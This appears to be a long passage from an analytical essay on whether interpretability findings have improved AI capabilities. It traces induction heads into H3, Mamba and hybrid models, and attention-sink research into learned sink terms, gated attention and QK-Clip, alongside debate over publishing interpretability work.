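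Researchers have also proposed other explanations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes part of batch normalisation's benefit to separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so training can adjust each independently. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another account, in which normalisation makes a residual network rely on its shorter paths at first.

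Batch normalisation therefore supports P2 better than its history first suggests. Ioffe and Szegedy did have a reason to expect it to work. Researchers had long known that networks learn faster when their inputs have mean zero and equal variance, and the two extended this to every layer. But they plotted the activations after they had the idea, and people adopted the method because it made networks train much faster, so the process was close to empirical search accompanied by a plausible explanation.

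The case still poses a problem for the reply. Batch normalisation led to layer normalisation and then to RMSNorm, and leading language models use some method of this kind. An incorrect account of what happens inside a network can still lead to a lasting improvement, so a defender of the reply can't assume that interpretability findings are harmless just because many of them will turn out to be wrong. The mistaken account also influenced later designs directly. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), published two years before Santurkar and colleagues' experiments, describes a method for removing covariate shift without relying on batch statistics.

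### Looking at what the units had learned

All these fixes relied on quantities such as means, variances and gradient sizes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) looked at what individual units responded to, which is closer to modern interpretability. Potts cites their work as an early case of interpretability improving a model.

Zeiler and Fergus studied AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 by a wide margin. Its early layers apply small filters across the image, then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. To see what caused a unit to activate, Zeiler and Fergus set all the other activations in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards. They put each strongest response back where it came from, using positions recorded during the forward pass, set negative values to zero, and applied the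 same filters in reverse. Repeating this down to the pixels gave a picture of the pattern that activated the unit. For each unit, they compared the nine images that activated it most strongly. The images for one unit near the top seemed unrelated, but the pictures showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

The pictures also exposed faults in the first two layers. Many first-layer filters detected either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and some were "dead", with no useful pattern. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a system samples an image too coarsely. AlexNet applied filters of 11 by 11 pixels and moved them four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the step, or stride, to two. This left fewer dead filters and removed the aliasing.

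On the same five-guess measure, their copy of AlexNet had an error of 18.1%, and the revised network 16.5%. Some of this gain may have come from differences other than the two changes. The revised network had full connections in three middle layers where AlexNet's designers had left some out to split the network across two chips. Moving the filters two pixels at a time also quadruples the number of positions, so even with smaller filters the first layer needs about 60% more operations. Simply making the middle layers larger lowered the error further, to 16.0%.

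Inspection probably saved time here. A training run took about 12 days on one graphics chip, so trying each of five filter sizes with each of three strides would have taken one chip six months. But a laboratory with fifteen chips could have done it in 12 days, and developers were already experimenting with filter sizes. The finding did spread. VGG's designers cited the smaller filters and stride, then went further by applying 3 by 3 filters at every pixel. He and colleagues used Zeiler and Fergus's filter size and stride in their first layer, mainly for speed.

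The fix did not carry over to transformers. Since 2020 many vision transformers have cut the image into separate patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, which amounts to a stride of 16. This works because they keep far more numbers for each patch. A standard model has 768 activations per patch, as many as the patch has colour values (16 × 16 × 3), so it need not lose any detail. The filter size was partly a judgement about images, and it became obsolete, as Sutton would expect.

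Initialisation and normalisation contain no such judgement. They work for text, sound and images alike, and deeper networks need them more, so P3 is wrong for changes of this kind. They fit Sutton's advice to build in methods that help a network discover things for itself. But they also involve the least interpretability. Developers already routinely record the size of activations and gradients, so a safety researcher who published such statistics today would tell them little new. A description of what particular units compute could be new to them, but the one early improvement that came from such a description was modest and specific to one design.

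## Did the discovery of induction heads lead to better language models?

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described what units called induction heads compute in language models. About a year later, the designers of an alternative to the transformer used this description to find out what their own kind of network lacked. Several large models now use descendants of that design. But most of the parts came from other sources, and an automated search had found one of the most durable before anyone published on induction heads.

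### What an induction head does

An induction head lets a transformer continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. Suppose the text so far consists of four tokens, "Ada Byron met Ada". Two attention heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each token's activations the identity of the token before it. The activations at "Byron" now record both "Byron" and "preceded by Ada".
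2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" forms a query that matches tokens preceded by "Ada". It finds "Byron".
3. The head copies "Byron" to the current position, which makes it a more likely next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot implement it, because the second step needs the result of the first.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads may account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in a model's loss as it reads further into a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and compared the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period.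 On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" before.

Timing alone could mislead, so the researchers also intervened. When they removed the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. In another experiment they blended each token's key with the key of the token before it:

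new key = *s* × key of this token + (1 − *s*) × key of the previous token

The model learns a separate value of *s* for each head during training. This "smeared key" performs the function of the previous-token head. With it, even one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. The researchers did not test the effect of removing heads from their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational.

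"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" introduced smeared keys to test a hypothesis, not to build a better model. But many later designs, including the speedrun's smear module, also mix in a little of the previous token.

### What H3 took from the discovery

A state-space model reads text without comparing every pair of tokens. It keeps a list of numbers of fixed length, the state *x*, and updates it with each input *u*:

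*x*ᵢ = A*x*ᵢ₋₁ + B*u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = C*x*ᵢ + D*u*ᵢ

The output is *y*, and training sets the matrices A to D. The computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 these models predicted language much less well than transformers did. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to investigate why. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a sequence of 30 tokens, and the model must output whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a letter, and must give that letter's number.

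Existing state-space models did badly on at least one of these tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably store the token that follows a particular event, or compare tokens far apart. Their new layer, H3, was built to do both:

output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, as in attention, and SSM stands for state-space model. If the input contains the pair "a 3", the shift model delays "a" by one step so that it is available when "3" arrives. The first multiplication lets "3" through only if "a" came before it. The diagonal model then holds "3" in memory, and the second multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again. In an appendix, the researchers sketch the two-head circuit, following Olsson and colleagues, and note that the first head's attention pattern approximates the shift matrix. H3 therefore copies part of a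 learned circuit, and according to the bitter lesson, the advantage of using an insight in this way will fade.

The researchers tested two-layer models on the toy tasks and models of about 125 million parameters on web text:

| Model | Induction (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state-space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (GSS) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
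| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |

The diagnosis seems to have helped the pure model, which closed most of the gap to the transformer. The toy tasks contributed much less to the hybrid that beat the transformer. GSS fails both tasks, yet with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of H3, and its designers had already tried that combination. The toy scores were also an imperfect guide to performance on real text, where GSS did better than S4D despite doing worse on both tasks.

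The hybrid's advantage did not fade as its training data doubled from 5 billion to 10 billion tokens, although this range is far too narrow to support a forecast. After 10 billion tokens, it had the same perplexity, 10.7, as a transformer after 15 billion. Interpolating between the published results suggests that a transformer would have needed about 7.7 billion tokens to match the hybrid's score after 5 billion. In both cases, the transformer needed about 1.5 times as much data. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size trained on the same public collection of text.

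### Hyena and the debate of 2023

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the toy tasks harder by using longer sequences and more distinct tokens. They described these tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". From the results, they concluded that a substitute for attention should operate in a way that depends on the input, be able to connect any two positions, and have a number of parameters that does not grow in proportion to text length. Their substitute, Hyena, alternates long convolutions with multiplications, and H3 is a special case of it. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled 97.2% of the items correctly, against 0.6% for H3. In language models of about 350 million parameters, it roughly matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute. Most of the saving came from avoiding attention's comparisons, so it would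 vary with text length.

H3 had already alarmed some safety researchers on Twitter, and Chan remembered this as one of the reasons for writing about publication with Hobbhahn. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* then presented H3 and Hyena as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author thought capability spillover was a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. The post suggested learning from military researchers, who share results with one another without making them public, but its author was unsure that secrecy would be worth the lost scientific progress.

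Some reactions concerned interpretability research more broadly than H3. One commenter believed that papers using interpretability for capabilities were more numerous and better than those using it for alignment, and that the capabilities papers all seemed to build on Anthropic's study of transformer circuits. The commenter blamed the study's exploratory nature, arguing that if capabilities are the easier problem, people who investigate networks without a specific aim will mostly find ways to improve capabilities. The commenter therefore wanted safety researchers to investigate something narrower, such as a model's values. Another participant thought it unfair to judge an attempt at general understanding by whether it had already solved a particular safety problem. Someone else argued that if mechanistic interpretability had done little for safety, there was little reason to expect it to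 do much for capabilities. A further comment was that barriers to sharing would harm a young academic field, and that drawing capabilities researchers into interpretability would be a gain.

### The toy test was too easy

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), a team that included designers of H3 and Hyena, soon found in *Zoology* that both architectures still had the weakness the toy tasks were supposed to detect. They trained 17 language models and sorted the tokens of real text by whether they completed a pair already seen in the same passage but rare in the training data, such as a first name and surname. Tokens that did so made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap between transformers and gated convolutions, the family to which H3 and Hyena belong. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, while a Hyena model twenty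 times larger had 3.43.

In the older recall task, the model did one lookup, always at the end of the sequence, with a small vocabulary. Ordinary text requires many lookups at unpredictable distances. The researchers therefore designed multi-query associative recall, in which the model reads several pairs and then answers several queries about them. A convolution struggles with this because its filter is fixed after training. It can combine each token with the one nine places back, but it cannot choose the distance based on the tokens. In two-layer models, gated convolutions needed more units per layer as the sequences got longer, whereas attention solved the task with 64 units per layer at every length tested.

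Arora and colleagues then confirmed the diagnosis by fixing the problem. Their simple convolutional model, with about 360 million parameters, had a perplexity of 11.01, against a transformer's 9.44. With three attention layers that operated only on tokens that had occurred earlier in the passage, its perplexity fell to 9.54. Applying attention to randomly chosen tokens instead raised it to 12.94. With full attention in those three layers, the model reached 8.59 and used 18% less compute than the transformer.

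The researchers successfully explained why one design lags behind another by sorting prediction errors, proving theorems and running toy tasks. They named mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration but did not need to trace circuits in their trained models. The induction-head work had helped to make recall a standard test, but H3 and Hyena had scored perfectly on the original version of that test.

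### Mamba and Based

Earlier state-space models used the same rules for every token when writing to the state and reading from it. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and H3 co-designer Tri Dao introduced a model that calculates parts of these rules from the current token, so it can store a name and ignore a filler word. Its basic block merges H3's design with another standard part of the transformer, and keeps H3's shift as a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. Gu and Dao cited the induction-head research and used the induction task as a test. A small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task on sequences of a million.

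Again, success on that task did not mean good recall in general. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved that any recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text to solve multi-query recall. A model with a fixed memory must eventually forget something, so designers have to choose how much recall to give up to save memory.

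Their own architecture, Based, combines two older ideas. One is linear attention, which replaces the usual score for a query *q* and a key *k* with a product φ(*q*)·φ(*k*), where φ is a fixed function. The output for each query is then, up to a scaling factor,

φ(*q*)ᵀ × Σ φ(*k*ⱼ)*v*ⱼᵀ

where *v*ⱼ is the information that token *j* passes on. The sum does not contain *q*, so the model can keep it as a running total instead of storing every earlier token. Linear attention alone was too imprecise to pick out neighbouring tokens, so the researchers added ordinary attention over a window of 64 tokens. They trained models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and tested how well each one could find facts in a given text:

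| Model | Perplexity | Web pages (% correct) | Regulatory documents (% correct) | Questions about a passage (F1) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 42.0 | 73.2 | 36.2 | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Based beat Mamba by an average of 6.2 points on the three recall tests, and both generated text about 25 times as fast as the transformer. But on the regulatory documents, the transformer was three times as accurate as Based. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have missed most of that difference, because the two models' perplexities differed by only 2%.

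### From recall tests to hybrid models

A fixed memory cannot recall everything, so some developers compromise by using it in most layers and keeping full attention in a few. AI21's Jamba (2024) has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS (2025), with 560 billion parameters, has 57 layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, and seven of attention. It ranked among the top seven models in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

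In autumn 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear both adopted three linear layers for each attention layer. Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, whose designers had set out to improve Mamba-2, and Kimi Linear uses a refinement of it. These layers keep a running total like linear attention's, but they correct old entries instead of piling new ones on top:

new memory = old memory + β(*v* − *v*_old)*k*ᵀ

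Here *v*_old is what the memory currently returns for the key *k*, and β sets how strongly to correct it. If "Ada" was first paired with "Byron" and is now paired with "Lovelace", the layer can replace the old pairing. Moonshot's researchers tested their version on multi-query associative recall, so a leading laboratory was now using the test from *Zoology*. The savings they reported are mainly for long texts, with up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values and up to six times faster generation with a million tokens of context.

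By 2026 researchers were studying such hybrids as a class, in papers such as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), both of which cite Kimi Linear. An earlier systematic comparison of 72 models by Dustin Wang and colleagues found that the mix of layers hardly affected ordinary language modelling, while recall improved as the share of full attention rose, as one would expect from the theorem about fixed memories.

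In 2023, Chan judged that interpretability had contributed nothing lasting to state-of-the-art models. That was reasonable then, and it is still true of H3 and Hyena as language models, though Evo 2, a large model of DNA, uses descendants of Hyena. As a forecast for the whole line of work, it has held up poorly, because Hunyuan-TurboS was close to the top of the field and uses Mamba-2 layers, whose descent from H3 is documented. But the existence of competitive models with these layers is not evidence that the layers made them more capable, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their best models.

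Some hybrids have also done worse at scale. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its models in early 2025, then returned to full attention in every layer for M2 that October. Its engineers said their hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. MiniMax's linear layers had a different origin from Mamba's, so this is not a direct failure of anything derived from induction heads. It does illustrate the pattern in P3, since the weakness appeared only in large models.

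### Short convolutions and Canon layers

The simplest part of H3, a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it, has lasted best. Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear all contain one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu generalised the idea as "Canon layers", which compute weighted sums of neighbouring tokens' activations and can be added to almost any architecture. On synthetic tasks, they roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a model could manage. They also made transformers without position encoding perform as well as those with rotary encoding, and simple linear attention perform as well as Mamba-2.

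According to the follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Canon layers at all four possible points in each block add only 0.151% to the parameter count of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.069% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model. Linear models usually already have a convolution at one of these points, so hybrids such as Kimi Linear include part of the Canon design, though they don't use the name.

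Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain in multi-step reasoning, and most of it came from later layers. If Canon layers only supplied the first step of an induction head, one would expect them to help most near the input. Acting as ready-made previous-token heads therefore does not account for most of their benefit. Allen-Zhu found the layers by training models on controlled synthetic tasks, and credits an earlier idea about uniform attention, which averages tokens without comparing them.

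### Would designers have got there anyway?

Most of the ideas behind this work are older than the discovery of induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back through neural memory models from 1969 and 1982, and researchers were using it to test new architectures by 2014. Fu and colleagues took their version of the test from a 2016 study of networks with rapidly changing weights. They credit linear attention, from 2020, as an inspiration for H3, and compare H3's multiplications to the gates of an LSTM. The correction rule in Gated DeltaNet dates from 1960, and other researchers had applied it to linear attention by 2021.

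Short convolutions provide the clearest test because an automated search found them without any theory. In September 2021, three months before Anthropic first described induction heads, David So and colleagues at Google published Primer, a transformer improved by this search. The program altered the network's operations, trained the variants and kept the best. One of the two main improvements it found was a convolution over three neighbouring tokens, applied to the queries, keys and values. This is close to a smeared key, though the search did not use the concept of a previous-token head.

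Olsson and colleagues did give designers a reason to care about recall. Before 2022 it was one toy task among many, and designers had little reason to think that success on it would carry over to language. Fu and colleagues chose their tasks because of the claim that recall accounts for most in-context learning. This choice also made experiments much cheaper. Although the first version of the test proved too easy, designers could find a fault by training a two-layer network on 5,000 examples before paying to train a language model on 50 billion tokens.

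Of the factors behind expected spillover, *a*, the probability that someone turns a finding into a design, was high here, since H3 appeared nine months after the main study of induction heads. The survival of short convolutions in large models suggests that *s*, the chance of lasting at scale, was not negligible either. The reply is strongest on *n*, the share of the gain that nobody else would have produced. Many researchers were already working on efficient alternatives to attention, with a strong commercial motive, and someone would probably have found the recall problem by noticing errors on repeated names. The discovery of induction heads most likely brought these models forward by months, and they would probably have been developed without it.

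## Has studying odd attention behaviour changed today's leading models?

Several leading open-weight models now include small changes to attention that began with researchers noticing something strange inside a trained network. Most of those researchers worked on efficiency, computer vision or training stability, not in the field known as interpretability. These changes are the hardest cases for the bitter lesson reply, and whether they undermine it depends heavily on what counts as interpretability.

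### Why attention collects on the first token

The function that turns an attention head's scores *z* into weights is called softmax:

weight of token *j* = e^(*z*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*z*ₖ)

The weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero. Suppose a head specialises in finding earlier uses of a name, and the text contains none. If all four available tokens score −4, each gets a weight of 25%, and the head mixes information from four irrelevant tokens into the model's activations. Models usually learn to avoid this by giving one token a high score for almost any query while passing on almost no information from it. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The first token works well as one because every later token can attend to it.

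A designer can provide a cleaner way out by adding a term to the denominator:

weight of token *j* = e^(*z*ⱼ) / (e^*s* + Σ e^(*z*ₖ))

With *s* = 0, the extra term is 1, and the four-token example changes as follows:

| Scores | Ordinary softmax | With the sink term |
|---|---|---|
| No match (all four tokens score −4) | 25% each, 100% in total | 1.7% each, 6.8% in total |
| One match (one token scores 5, the others −4) | 99.96% on the match | 99.3% on the match |

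The head can now output almost nothing, and it loses very little when there is relevant information to attend to. The engineer Evan Miller proposed this version in a July 2023 blog post.

### How researchers found the sink

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a long conversation fills up memory. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that if only the most recent ones are kept, the model's predictions become far worse as soon as the first few tokens drop out. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought this down to 5.40.

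"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" showed that nearly every layer of a smaller Llama model attended heavily to the first token. Deleting that token removes most of the softmax denominator, so the weights on all the others jump. When the first four tokens were replaced with line breaks, perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, which suggests that their content mattered little. The paper's fix, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the most recent ones. It let existing models process four million tokens of text, up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at every step. It did not give them a longer memory, because they still forgot everything in between.

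Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters. One had a learned sink token at the start of every text and needed to keep only that token for streaming. Another used Miller's formula, which worked less well, and still relied on several initial tokens. At this size, the learned sink made the model easier to run but barely improved its predictions. When all three models kept four initial tokens, their perplexities were almost identical, between 18.01 and 18.05.

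Later experiments supported the softmax explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks even in small models, but none in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, where the weights don't have to add up to one.

### Massive activations and low-precision arithmetic

Sinks often occur together with a few enormous activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four of these among the roughly 40,000 numbers in one layer's output in LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median of all the numbers was 0.2. Setting the four to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on a set of simple tests from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual average value changed nothing, so the model was evidently using them as constants. When the researchers gave each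 attention head an extra learned key and value to serve this purpose, training no longer produced massive activations.

Such large activations are a problem because developers like to store numbers in few bits, which saves memory and time. An 8-bit format has about 127 steps on each side of zero. If one scale must cover values up to 2,600, each step is about 20 wide, and every activation below 10 rounds to zero. In LLaMA2-7B, this would leave only about a hundred of the 40,000 activations nonzero.

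Tim Dettmers and colleagues described a related problem, outlier features, in 2022. These are whole dimensions that are large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs at only one or two. Giving each token its own scale confines the damage from a massive activation to the token that contains it, but it doesn't help with a dimension that is large at nearly every token. Dettmers and colleagues kept those dimensions in 16 bits and the rest in 8, which roughly halved the memory a large model needed. They had found that outlier features spread to every layer at around 6.7 billion parameters, so their fix became more useful as models grew.

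Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm, a chip company, traced similar outliers in BERT and in vision models to heads that training had pushed toward leaving the activations unchanged. In June 2023 they proposed two remedies, including a gate that lets a head reduce its output. They wanted to make models easier to compress.

### Register tokens

Vision transformers have a similar quirk. In September 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues, mostly at Meta, noticed bright specks in the attention maps of DINOv2, the company's image model. About 2% of the image patches, usually in plain background, had activations roughly ten times as large as the others. Only the larger versions had them. The researchers trained simple classifiers on these patches and found that the patches held little information about their own part of the image but a lot about the whole image. They concluded that the network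 was reusing uninformative patches as scratch space, so they added a few blank "register" tokens for it to use instead.

Adding registers removed the specks from the attention maps. Accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but the cleaner maps were considerably better for locating objects. Meta kept the registers in DINOv3, a 2025 model with seven billion parameters. Sun and colleagues doubt the original explanation for why registers work. They found that registers hold much the same values whatever the image, which suggests that they act as constants rather than summarise the picture. Batch normalisation also stayed in use after its original explanation came into doubt.

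### Learned sinks in production models

OpenAI adopted a version of the sink term in its open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head learns its own value of *s*, which lets it "pay no attention to any tokens". The card cites Miller and the StreamingLLM research but gives no measurement of the benefit.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) does. Its engineers wanted most layers to attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which cuts the memory for stored keys and values nearly sixfold. They compared several designs in a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens:

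| Design | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (varied reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer attends to the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no sink term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, with sink term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

On three of the four tests, adding the sink term raised scores by more than the short windows had lowered them. This fits with StreamingLLM, because a short window soon excludes the first token, which usually serves as the sink. The comparison covers only one model size. Xiaomi used the design in a 309-billion-parameter model, while noting that researchers still disagree about the theory.

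*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same learned term in a model that handles a million tokens of context, and credits OpenAI and the StreamingLLM research for it. MiniMax tried the term and dropped it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that some heads used the new sink while others kept using the first token, and that perplexity did not consistently improve. MiniMax's design differs from Xiaomi's, so the two results are compatible. The term seems most useful where the architecture removes the natural sink.

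### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team arrived at a stronger fix mainly by trying things out. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants, in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. The best one multiplies each head's output by a gate that depends on the current token:

gated output = output × σ(*xW*)

Here *x* is the token's activations, *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate had these effects:

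| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 1,053 | 94 |
| Perplexity | 6.026 | 5.761 |
| MMLU | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Spending the same number of extra parameters on more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

A learned sink is a simpler gate. Its formula is equivalent to the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by σ(L − *s*), where L is the logarithm of Σ e^(*z*ₖ). In the example with no match, L is −2.6 and the gate is 6.8% open, which is the total in the table. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this equivalence to treat sinks as gates that form during training without being designed. Qwen's gate is more flexible because training can set it separately from the attention scores.

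The order of events matters for P2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists Qwen's gate among the changes that research on sinks motivated, but Qiu and colleagues give a different account. They had been testing an architecture that used gates to choose between experts, and found that much of the gain remained with only one expert to choose, which suggested that the gate itself was valuable. They examined sinks afterwards, to explain why some variants did better than others. They did this carefully. For example, when they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the sink returned and most of the improvement in perplexity disappeared. But the winning design came from a broad search, and Bondarenko and colleagues had already published a gate of this general kind.

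Evidence on whether the gate helps as much at larger scale is mixed. In the 28-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity by 1.3% after 400 billion tokens and by 0.8% after 3.5 trillion. The advantage seems to shrink with more training, but the two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, and perplexity is an unreliable guide to compute saved. In a deeper model trained on a trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity by 3.6%. At a higher learning rate, this model failed to train without the gate and improved slightly with it. Much of the gate's value therefore seems to come from keeping difficult training runs stable.

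The gate also helped when the researchers stretched a model's context from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 without retraining. On a long-context test at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suspect that models relying on sinks adapt badly when the position encoding changes, but they offer no proof.

Other developers have since used gates in much larger models. Moonshot's launch post for its Kimi K3 model (Kimi, 2026) lists gated attention among the advances that made training stable at 2.8 trillion parameters. It also reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure reflects all the changes in design, training and data combined. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Moonshot replaced the attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers for K3.1 Pro in November 2026 but kept the gates. Raschka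 also finds gated attention in Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta.

### Attention scores that grow out of control

Another odd attention behaviour can make training fail. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google were scaling up a vision transformer, and at about eight billion parameters its loss diverged after a few thousand steps. They found that some attention scores had grown so large that each head put nearly all its weight on a single token. The transformer's designers had tried to prevent this by dividing scores by √*d*.

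Google's researchers borrowed query-key normalisation, which Alex Henry and colleagues had introduced in 2020 for translation between languages with little training data. It gives every query and key a standard size. If each is a list of 128 numbers, their score can't exceed √128, or about 11, unless training increases the scale again. Google used this change to train a model with 22 billion parameters. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced the instability in small models by raising the learning rate, so engineers could study it with less computation.

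Moonshot met the problem again when it scaled up Muon, the optimiser that had done well in the NanoGPT speedrun. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test model with 53 billion parameters whose largest attention scores soon passed 1,000. Moonshot could not use query-key normalisation, because its type of attention stores keys in compressed form and never rebuilds them in full while generating text. The developers used algebra to find another solution. A score can't exceed the sizes of the two tokens' activations multiplied by the sizes of the query and key weight matrices. A separate normalisation step already limited the activations, so the weights had to be growing.

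Their rule, QK-Clip, therefore shrinks the weights. After each training step, it takes the largest score S that each head produced and compares it with a threshold of 100:

γ = min(1, 100/S)

query weights → √γ × query weights, key weights → √γ × key weights

If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25, so clipping halves both sets of weights and the score falls to 100. Only a few heads had runaway scores, so the developers clipped only those heads, each one separately.

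K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads triggered the clipping rule at least once. After that, all the scores stayed below the threshold, so the rule had no further effect. In a small model, clipping at a much stricter threshold of 30 made no visible difference to the loss, which suggests that clipping does little harm. The evidence that K2 needed it comes from the 53-billion-parameter run, not from an unclipped run of K2.

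Attention scores above 100 are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in a finished Qwen model that works well. The heads responsible were attention sinks, and their scores barely changed during further training, so clipping was unnecessary. Other developers still normalise queries and keys. *DeepSeek-V4* describes rescaling them just before attention to prevent exploding scores, and says only that this "may improve training stability".

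### What counts as interpretability

Potts cites research on outliers and attention sinks as proof that interpretability has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He accepts that much of this research was informal analysis mixed with intuition and experiment, but insists that it is still interpretability. The sceptics he is answering see little interpretability in AI's main achievements, which is understandable if one counts only the dedicated field, with its circuits and purpose-built methods.

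| Fix | Who looked inside, and at what | Did the inspection come first? | Evidence at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sink term | Efficiency researchers, at attention weights | Yes | A clear gain at 32 billion parameters, none in MiniMax's test |
| Register tokens | Vision researchers, at the size and content of patch activations | Yes | In use at 7 billion parameters |
| Gated attention | Compression researchers in 2023, then model designers in 2025 | Yes in 2023, mostly no in 2025 | Tested up to 15 billion parameters, in use at 2.8 trillion |
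| Query-key normalisation and QK-Clip | Engineers, at the largest attention scores | Yes, for their use in large models | The problem appears mainly in large runs |

On Potts's definition, the reply faces a serious problem. Contrary to P3, people looked at internals, explained what they saw and made changes that survived in some of the largest open models. The changes also don't build in the kind of knowledge Sutton warns against. A sink term only removes the requirement that the attention weights add up to one.

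On the narrow definition, the reply holds almost entirely, because detailed mechanistic accounts came after the fixes. In April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced GPT-2's attention sink to three interacting components and concluded that no single mechanism explains sinks in all transformers. In October, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) showed that changing one number in an early layer of a small Llama model cuts the first token's share of attention in the next layer from 89% to 46%. A month later, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) used a 410-million-parameter model to explain how gating suppresses massive activations. By then, developers had been training large models with gates for a year.

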